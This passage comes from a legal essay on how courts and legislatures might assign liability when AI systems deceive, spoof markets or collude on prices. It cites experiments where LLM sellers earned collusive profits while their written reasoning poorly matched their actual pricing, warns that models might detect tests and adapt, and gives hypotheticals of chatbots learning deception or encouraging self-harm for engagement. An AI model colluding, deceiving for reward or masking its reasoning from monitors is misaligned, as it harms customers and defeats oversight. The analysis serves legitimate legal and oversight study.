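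With two sellers, a separate language model extracted the claims about cause and effect from each model's reasoning, such as a claim that the competitor's price affected its own. Lee and Park then used statistical tests to find which factors actually predicted later prices, sales and profits. A faithfulness score of 1 means that the claims matched the statistics perfectly. With three sellers, they used a simpler score, based on which competitors each model mentioned and whose prices predicted whose. The results for six of the models were:

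| Model | Profit gain, two sellers | Profit gain, three sellers | Faithfulness, two sellers | Faithfulness, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

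A negative profit gain means the sellers earned less than they would have under normal competition. The three models not shown also had negative profit gains. The correlation between profit gain and faithfulness was −0.30 with two sellers and 0.25 with three, and neither was statistically significant. GPT-5 described the influences on prices most accurately and still earned well above the competitive level.

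In markets with two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned almost as much as a monopolist would, and its faithfulness score was the second lowest of the nine models. Lee and Park say its score was also below the open models' median with three sellers, but in their figures it is above that median and third of eight models overall. The mismatch between collusion and faithful reasoning is therefore less consistent than they suggest. Each model also had only six runs with three sellers.

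Lee and Park compared the attitude each model expressed with how it priced. The Claude models were the most consistent, pricing cooperatively when they wrote about cooperating. A regulator who read their reasoning could have spotted the coordination. The results support Lee and Park's conclusion that reading a model's reasoning is not enough of a safeguard on its own, but not their subtitle's claim that it "cannot detect" collusion.

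The faithfulness score also measures something narrower than honesty. A model that outputs "I am watching my competitor's price" can score well whether it is going to undercut that price or match it. Competition law requires an agreement for collusion, and even a model whose output openly discusses keeping prices high has not necessarily agreed with anyone.

### Logs, repeated tests and internal analysis

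A court should distinguish what people wrote, which can show their own intent, from what the program wrote. A program's written reasoning can show what a person knew if that person read it, but it is not a confession by the firm. For example, a manager who had read "place large bid, wait for price to rise, sell, cancel" would have trouble denying that she knew what the program was doing.

Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences when a company cannot reconstruct what its system did. That makes sense if the company deleted the logs to hide them. US federal courts can already tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. If a company kept every record and still cannot explain its neural network, it may have been careless to use the network, but its failure to explain is hardly evidence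 that it meant to deceive anyone.

Repeated tests could provide better evidence. Suppose an expert runs a trading program 1,000 times in a simulated market, and it places a large bid in 900 of the runs. When the expert makes the price rise without the bid, the program bids in only 50. When the expert changes something irrelevant, such as the name of the share, it still bids in about 900. These results would strongly suggest that it bids to raise the price. The firm would need to preserve the version of the program that made the trades, along with its prompt and settings. Lee and Park propose similar tests for pricing agents, but warn that a model might detect the test and adapt its reasoning.

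Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model. They might find a signal that tracks how other traders are likely to react, and then block it. If the large bids stopped and the rest of the trading continued as before, that would support the results of the repeated tests. A signal labelled "deception" would prove much less by itself, because it might also appear when the model processes a news story about fraud. American judges must check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. They should ask how often the method gives the wrong answer on programs built for a known purpose.

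### Misleading words and convenient excuses

Words like "intend" can make people imagine a human mind where there is none. Ward and colleagues cite a warning by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan against casually saying that language models believe or know things. They reply that a testable definition makes such words precise, but acknowledge that their behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room, and would leave it off if the room were certain to warm up anyway, so by this test the thermostat intends to warm the room. That is harmless in a technical paper, but jurors who hear that a program "intended to deceive" may picture a dishonest employee. An expert could avoid this by saying that the program placed the order because of the order's effect on the price.

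Machine intent could also give people an excuse. A company might argue that the program chose to mislead the customer, so the company did not cause the loss. AB 316 bans that defence, but only in California. Gervais and Nay try to prevent the defence by refusing to treat the program as a possible defendant, as do Mukherjee and Chang.

That rule keeps responsibility with people, but not necessarily with the right ones. Mukherjee and Chang describe a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company and instead charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge was reasonable because the driver had been distracted, but the criminal case did not cover the company's decisions about designing and testing the car.

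Attributing a program's intent to its owner could hurt victims. Liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended. If a court treated a chatbot's intent to mislead customers as the intent of the small company that owned it, the company's insurer might refuse to pay. The customers could then recover less than if the company had been found merely careless.

Halpern's paper includes a separate measure of blame that does not require intent. It compares what somebody did with what they could have done instead:

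blame = (risk of harm − risk under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Suppose an untested trading program has a 30% chance of learning to spoof, and testing would cut this to 5% but cost $1 million. If N is $5 million, the firm's blame for releasing the program untested is 0.25 × (5 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A court can use the risk the firm should have known about, even if nobody there knew it. Halpern leaves the choice of N largely open, so a judge cannot use the formula to decide how much a firm should have been willing to spend.

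## Should liability depend on intent at all?

Liability often need not depend on intent when a victim wants compensation. If a chatbot misleads a customer, a court can ask whether the company took reasonable care, or whether the answer was likely to mislead, without examining anyone's state of mind. Intent is harder to remove from criminal law, and from wrongs such as spoofing and price fixing, where it helps distinguish unlawful conduct from ordinary business. Legislatures disagree about whether to require intent. The EU bans some manipulative AI because of its effects, while Texas bans AI manipulation only if it was intentional.

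### The argument for objective standards

Ayres and Balkin argue for objective standards in four steps:

1. Current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do.
2. The law uses subjective tests mainly to protect human liberty.
3. Programs have no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not frighten them into silence.
4. Courts should therefore apply objective standards to programs and hold the people behind them responsible.

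Their main example of a subjective test that protects liberty is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which a man had sent a singer hundreds of disturbing messages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show he was at least aware that his messages could come across as threats. Justice Kagan reasoned that people who are unsure what the law allows will hold back even lawful speech.

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably. Stricter duties would remain, so a firm that used AI to do a trustee's job would still owe its clients the highest standard of care. The aim is to stop people from reducing their legal duties by replacing an employee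 with software.

In defamation, they compare a language model to a badly designed product, not to a careless journalist, because a model doesn't research a story before publishing it. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep fixing new problems. They would also have to warn users when the risk of defamation was high, but a warning would not excuse a careless design. Under that rule, OpenAI's warnings would have helped it less in the *Walters* case.

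Users do have intentions, so ordinary defamation law would apply to them with some changes. Before publishing a chatbot's accusation, a user would have to take reasonable steps to check it. If a user wrote a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, courts would treat that as actual malice.

### Does the argument need programs to lack intentions?

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues dispute the claim that programs lack intentions. They argue that an intention is largely a disposition to pursue a result and avoid whatever would prevent it. Developers, they say, arguably try to train such dispositions into their models. The formal tests of a program's purpose give this view some support, although the tests sometimes give wrong results.

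Ayres and Balkin could concede that a program can have intentions without losing much of their argument. Such a program still would not censor itself for fear of a lawsuit, so the reason for protecting nervous speakers would not apply to it. But if courts could reliably measure a program's purpose, they could consider it where it matters instead of substituting a standard of reasonable care.

A bigger problem is that the presumption of intent and the duty of care can lead to opposite results. Every company with a chatbot can foresee that it will make some false statements. If the law presumes that the program intended them, the company could be liable for lying no matter how careful it was, whereas it might owe nothing if the law requires only reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin use only the duty of care, the better half of their proposal, in their defamation example.

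The presumption is based on the rule that people intend results they know to be substantially certain. But "foreseeable" also covers many results that are much less certain. A driver can foresee an accident whenever she starts her car, but nobody would say she intends one.

### Subjective tests do more than protect liberty

The liberty argument explains the actual malice rule well but spoofing less well, because the intent to cancel is part of what makes the order misleading. An engineer who has to take reasonable care that her program does not spoof needs to know what counts as a spoof. The program may cancel thousands of honest orders a day, so somebody has to define the forbidden pattern by something other than cancellation, such as the false signal it sends. Price fixing raises the same problem, since a high price may be lawful if nobody agreed on it.

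The argument for liability without intent is strongest for false statements, because a statement can be false and harmful whatever anyone intended. In those cases, a court can drop the mental element and still identify a wrong.

### Whose speech could liability chill?

The threat of liability can deter a developer even though a program can't feel fear. A developer that had to pay damages for careless falsehoods about politicians might stop its chatbot from discussing their legal troubles. Users would then lose true answers as well as false ones, and would know less about the people they vote for.

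Ayres and Balkin answer that the First Amendment generally gives the same protection whether a court focuses on speakers or listeners. A newspaper that knowingly lies about a senator can't defend itself by saying its readers wanted to hear the lie. This shows that listeners can't demand more protection than a human speaker would get, but not why they should get less when the same information comes from a chatbot. The actual malice rule also benefits readers, because newspapers publish more true stories about powerful people when an honest mistake is unlikely to ruin the publisher.

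Ayres and Balkin seem to accept part of this objection. They favour negligence in defamation partly because they want the law to adapt "without chilling useful innovations". They therefore treat a developer's fear of lawsuits as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, but apparently not as a reason to prefer actual malice to negligence. They could reply that reasonable care is a moderate burden, and that newspapers already owe it to private people. That reply is fair, but the case for their proposal then depends on how much useful speech it would suppress, which nobody has measured.

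American courts have not settled how far free speech protects AI output. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's case was not prepared at that stage to treat Character.AI's output as speech, although she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights. Judge Caproni later treated RealPage's rent recommendations as commercial speech. The actual malice rule comes from the Constitution, so a legislature could not replace it for chatbots unless a court decided that the rule does not apply to them.

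### Why the argument is weaker in criminal law

Ayres and Balkin mention criminal law as a field where intent matters, but they do not work through a criminal case. Their argument is much weaker there, because the defendant may be an engineer who could go to prison, and subjective tests protect her liberty even if her program has none.

The presumption of intent would also raise a constitutional problem in criminal trials. *Gypsum* had already rejected a similar jury instruction, and in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids such instructions in criminal cases. A presumption about what a *program* intended might avoid this rule, but prosecutors could hardly use it to prove what the engineer intended.

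A legislature could instead make it a crime to release a trading program with gross carelessness. This would be fairer than convicting the engineer of spoofing, because the offense's name and sentence could reflect what she did wrong. Civil penalties for poor controls, like the one Knight Capital paid, are simpler and do not carry prison time.

### What the victim would have to prove

The alternatives to intent differ mainly in what they require a victim to prove, and in how the company can respond.

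| Basis of liability | What the victim must prove | The company's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Somebody responsible knew the output was false, or meant to cause the harm | Nobody knew |
| Negligence | The company failed to take a reasonable precaution, and that caused the loss | It was careful |
| Negligence with the burden reversed | The output was unlawful and caused the loss | It can prove that it was careful |
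| Product defect | The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that caused harm | The product was safe enough, or the law does not cover this harm |
| Strict liability | The output caused the loss | Something else caused the loss |
| Effects | The output was likely to mislead people, or had another forbidden effect | Reasonable people would not have been misled |

Negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take the same precautions. Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers about visas a year, and each costs a traveller $200. An automatic check that costs $50,000 a year would prevent 600 of them, avoiding $120,000 of losses, so it is worth buying. Adding a second check for $150,000 a year would prevent another 300 but avoid only $60,000 of losses, so it is not worth buying.

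If the agency buys the first check, a court would probably find that it took reasonable care. The 400 travellers who still get wrong answers would then bear $80,000 of losses themselves. Under strict liability, the agency would still buy only the first check, but it would have to compensate those travellers.

Strict liability could also change whether the agency uses a chatbot at all. If the chatbot saves $100,000 a year in wages, the agency gains $50,000 under negligence after paying for the check. Under strict liability it would lose $30,000, so it would go back to using staff, assuming they rarely made the same mistakes. That is a good result here because the chatbot costs travellers more than it saves the agency. But the calculation leaves out the value of correct answers to people who would otherwise have had no help, and a company that has to pay for every error may give fewer answers,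 including correct ones.

Negligence is hard to prove when the company holds all the test results. Ayres and Balkin cite a bill, introduced by Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner in December 2023, that would have eased this problem in securities law. It would have replaced scienter with strict liability unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. In effect, the company would have had to prove that it was not negligent. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

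Under an effects-based rule, a regulator can act because an output is likely to mislead people, even if no one has lost money yet. This makes such rules useful for preventing harm, but not necessarily for compensating anyone.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with either "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Under Recital 29, significant harm can include serious harm to someone's finances.

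The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret the word "purposefully" objectively, although it seems to require intent. The ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because manipulation earned it better ratings from human reviewers. It can also apply to a system that learned to deceive because deception improved its performance. One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities even though its provider designed it to encourage healthy habits.

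The Commission treats ordinary invented facts differently. A chatbot that "incidentally" gives false information may fall outside the ban, particularly if its provider warned users, added suitable safeguards and did not intend it for sensitive uses such as healthcare or elections. An authority may therefore have to decide whether a system learned to deceive people or merely made a mistake, which is close to asking about the program's purpose, although no human has to share it.

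Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the prohibitions should be read narrowly because the penalties are severe. The prohibitions took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since that August. No authority had announced any enforcement by early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

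The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left this ban unchanged but added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The new bans have applied since December 2, 2026. A provider can violate them without intending such images if the system's design makes the images reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and its safeguards are inadequate, while a user violates them only by using the system for the purpose of making such images.

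This division makes sense, and it is similar to what Ayres and Balkin propose for defamation. The provider chooses the safeguards for everyone, so a court can judge whether they were reasonable. A court can also ask what a user wanted, because each user makes a particular request, and someone who gets a banned image by accident has not broken the new rule.

### Texas requires intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, instead makes liability for several harms depend on intent. It bans developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to" encourage suicide, other self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans systems made with the "sole intent" of restricting constitutional rights, and systems made or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A system's unequal effect on a protected group does not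 by itself prove intent to discriminate.

Suppose a developer rewards a companion chatbot for keeping users talking, and it learns to do this by encouraging their despair. Some users harm themselves. Under the EU's ban, an authority could act on the chatbot's effect on users. Texas would probably have to show that somebody meant the chatbot to encourage self-harm, but the developer only wanted longer conversations. If managers read the transcripts and changed nothing, the state could prove knowledge, but the word "aims" in the Texas law suggests that the state must prove purpose.

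"Sole intent" is even harder to prove. A company that built a system partly to restrict people's rights and partly to save money could argue that restricting rights was not its sole intent. The requirement protects developers from liability for accidents, but also protects some who acted partly for a bad reason.

Only the state attorney general can enforce these rules, so victims cannot sue under them. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties then range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't, plus daily penalties if the violation continues. The attorney general had until September 1, 2026 to set up the online complaint system, so courts have had little time to interpret the intent requirements.

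One provision addresses the worry that companies will avoid looking for problems. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Read literally, the provision would also protect a company that found a violation and ignored it, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted.

### Defective software in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bases liability on whether a product was defective, regardless of intent. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

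A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because its software developed the dangerous behaviour later. If a company refuses to disclose evidence despite a court order, the court must presume that the product is defective, though the company can try to rebut this. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

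The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, so most victims of false fares, misleading trades and high prices could not claim under it. The directive also does not treat information as a product, so someone injured by a chatbot's bad medical advice would have to show that the software itself was defective.

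In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help other victims. Victims would still have had to show fault, but in some cases courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that governments and the Parliament were unlikely to agree on it. Victims with purely financial losses therefore still depend mainly on national liability law and consumer law.

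### Could AI agents refuse to break the law?

Compensation comes too late for some harms. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a team of government AI agents that hacks a presidential candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. A lawsuit afterwards would be a poor safeguard, partly because governments and their officials are often immune.

O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Agents would have to follow core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but would not have to obey every minor rule or avoid all legal risk. The law would impose duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights or making them legal persons.

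An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when that serves its principal. *Law-Following AI* (2025) compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. Making companies pay for their AI agents' wrongs would deter a henchman only if someone was likely to catch it.

An agent that has to refuse crimes must be able to recognise them, and many crimes have a mental element. Steering a bus off a bridge is easy to classify, but an agent about to cancel a large order must determine why it placed the order to tell whether it was a spoof.

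O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information in its input, and could use its instructions, its written reasoning or an analysis of its internal calculations as evidence of intent. They also suggest that facts repeated often in the training data might count as knowledge, but that would be too broad for the same reason as Mukherjee and Chang's similar proposal.

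Another option is to drop the mental element. An agent would break a special version of the law if it committed the forbidden act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. For fraud, the agent would mostly have to avoid making false statements to get people's money, which is a sensible rule even for an agent that never meant to deceive anybody.

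The approach works less well for spoofing. A market-making agent cannot avoid placing and cancelling orders, and a reasonable person might expect even an honest order to move the price if it is large. The law would still need a test of the agent's purpose or a different definition of the offence. Relying on the agent's own account of its purpose would be risky, because in the pricing and trading experiments, models' written reasoning was often a poor guide to what they did.

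A 2025 Rhode Island bill, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, has the same difficulty. It would make developers strictly liable for some injuries if their AI did something that would be negligence, an intentional civil wrong or a crime if a human adult had done it. The victim would not have to prove that the developer was at fault, but for wrongs that require intent, a court would still have to decide what state of mind the same conduct would show in a human.

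### One invented refund policy

Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells Lena that she can cancel a $400 booking for free until the day before she arrives. She books because of this answer and cancels two days before her stay. The hotel's real policy is that it gives no refunds. It had tested the chatbot thoroughly, including on cancellations, and nobody there knew about the answer. If each rule applied to her case, these would be the likely results:

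| Rule | Who wins? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deceit | Hotel | Nobody at the hotel knew the answer was false or was indifferent to its truth |
| Presumed intent | Lena | The hotel could foresee some false answers, so the law presumes the program intended this one |
| Negligent design | Hotel | It tested the chatbot carefully |
| Negligence with the burden reversed | Hotel, if it kept its test records | It can prove that it was careful |
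| Strict liability for false statements | Lena | The answer was false and cost her $400 |
| Contract, or consumer law based on effects | Lena, probably | A reasonable customer would have believed the answer |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Hotel | The error was incidental and the loss was small |
| Texas Act | Hotel | Nobody intended the answer, and Lena could not sue anyway |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Hotel | Lena lost only money |
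| Law-following AI | Neither | The agent may have broken its duty, but Lena needs another rule to recover her money |

Lena's best claims are in contract and consumer law, which already allow liability without intent. The laws written specifically for AI would not help her because they are aimed at more serious harms.

The results change if the hotel rewards the chatbot for bookings and it learns that inventing free cancellation persuades hesitant guests. The negligence claim becomes much stronger if the hotel never tested for false promises, since the reward made them an obvious risk. The EU's ban also becomes more relevant because the deception is no longer incidental. But a $400 loss may still not be significant harm, and any fine would not go to Lena. The deceit claim still fails if nobody at the hotel knows that the chatbot is misleading guests. If a manager had read the transcripts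 before Lena booked, realised this and left the chatbot running to keep the bookings, Lena could probably win that claim too.
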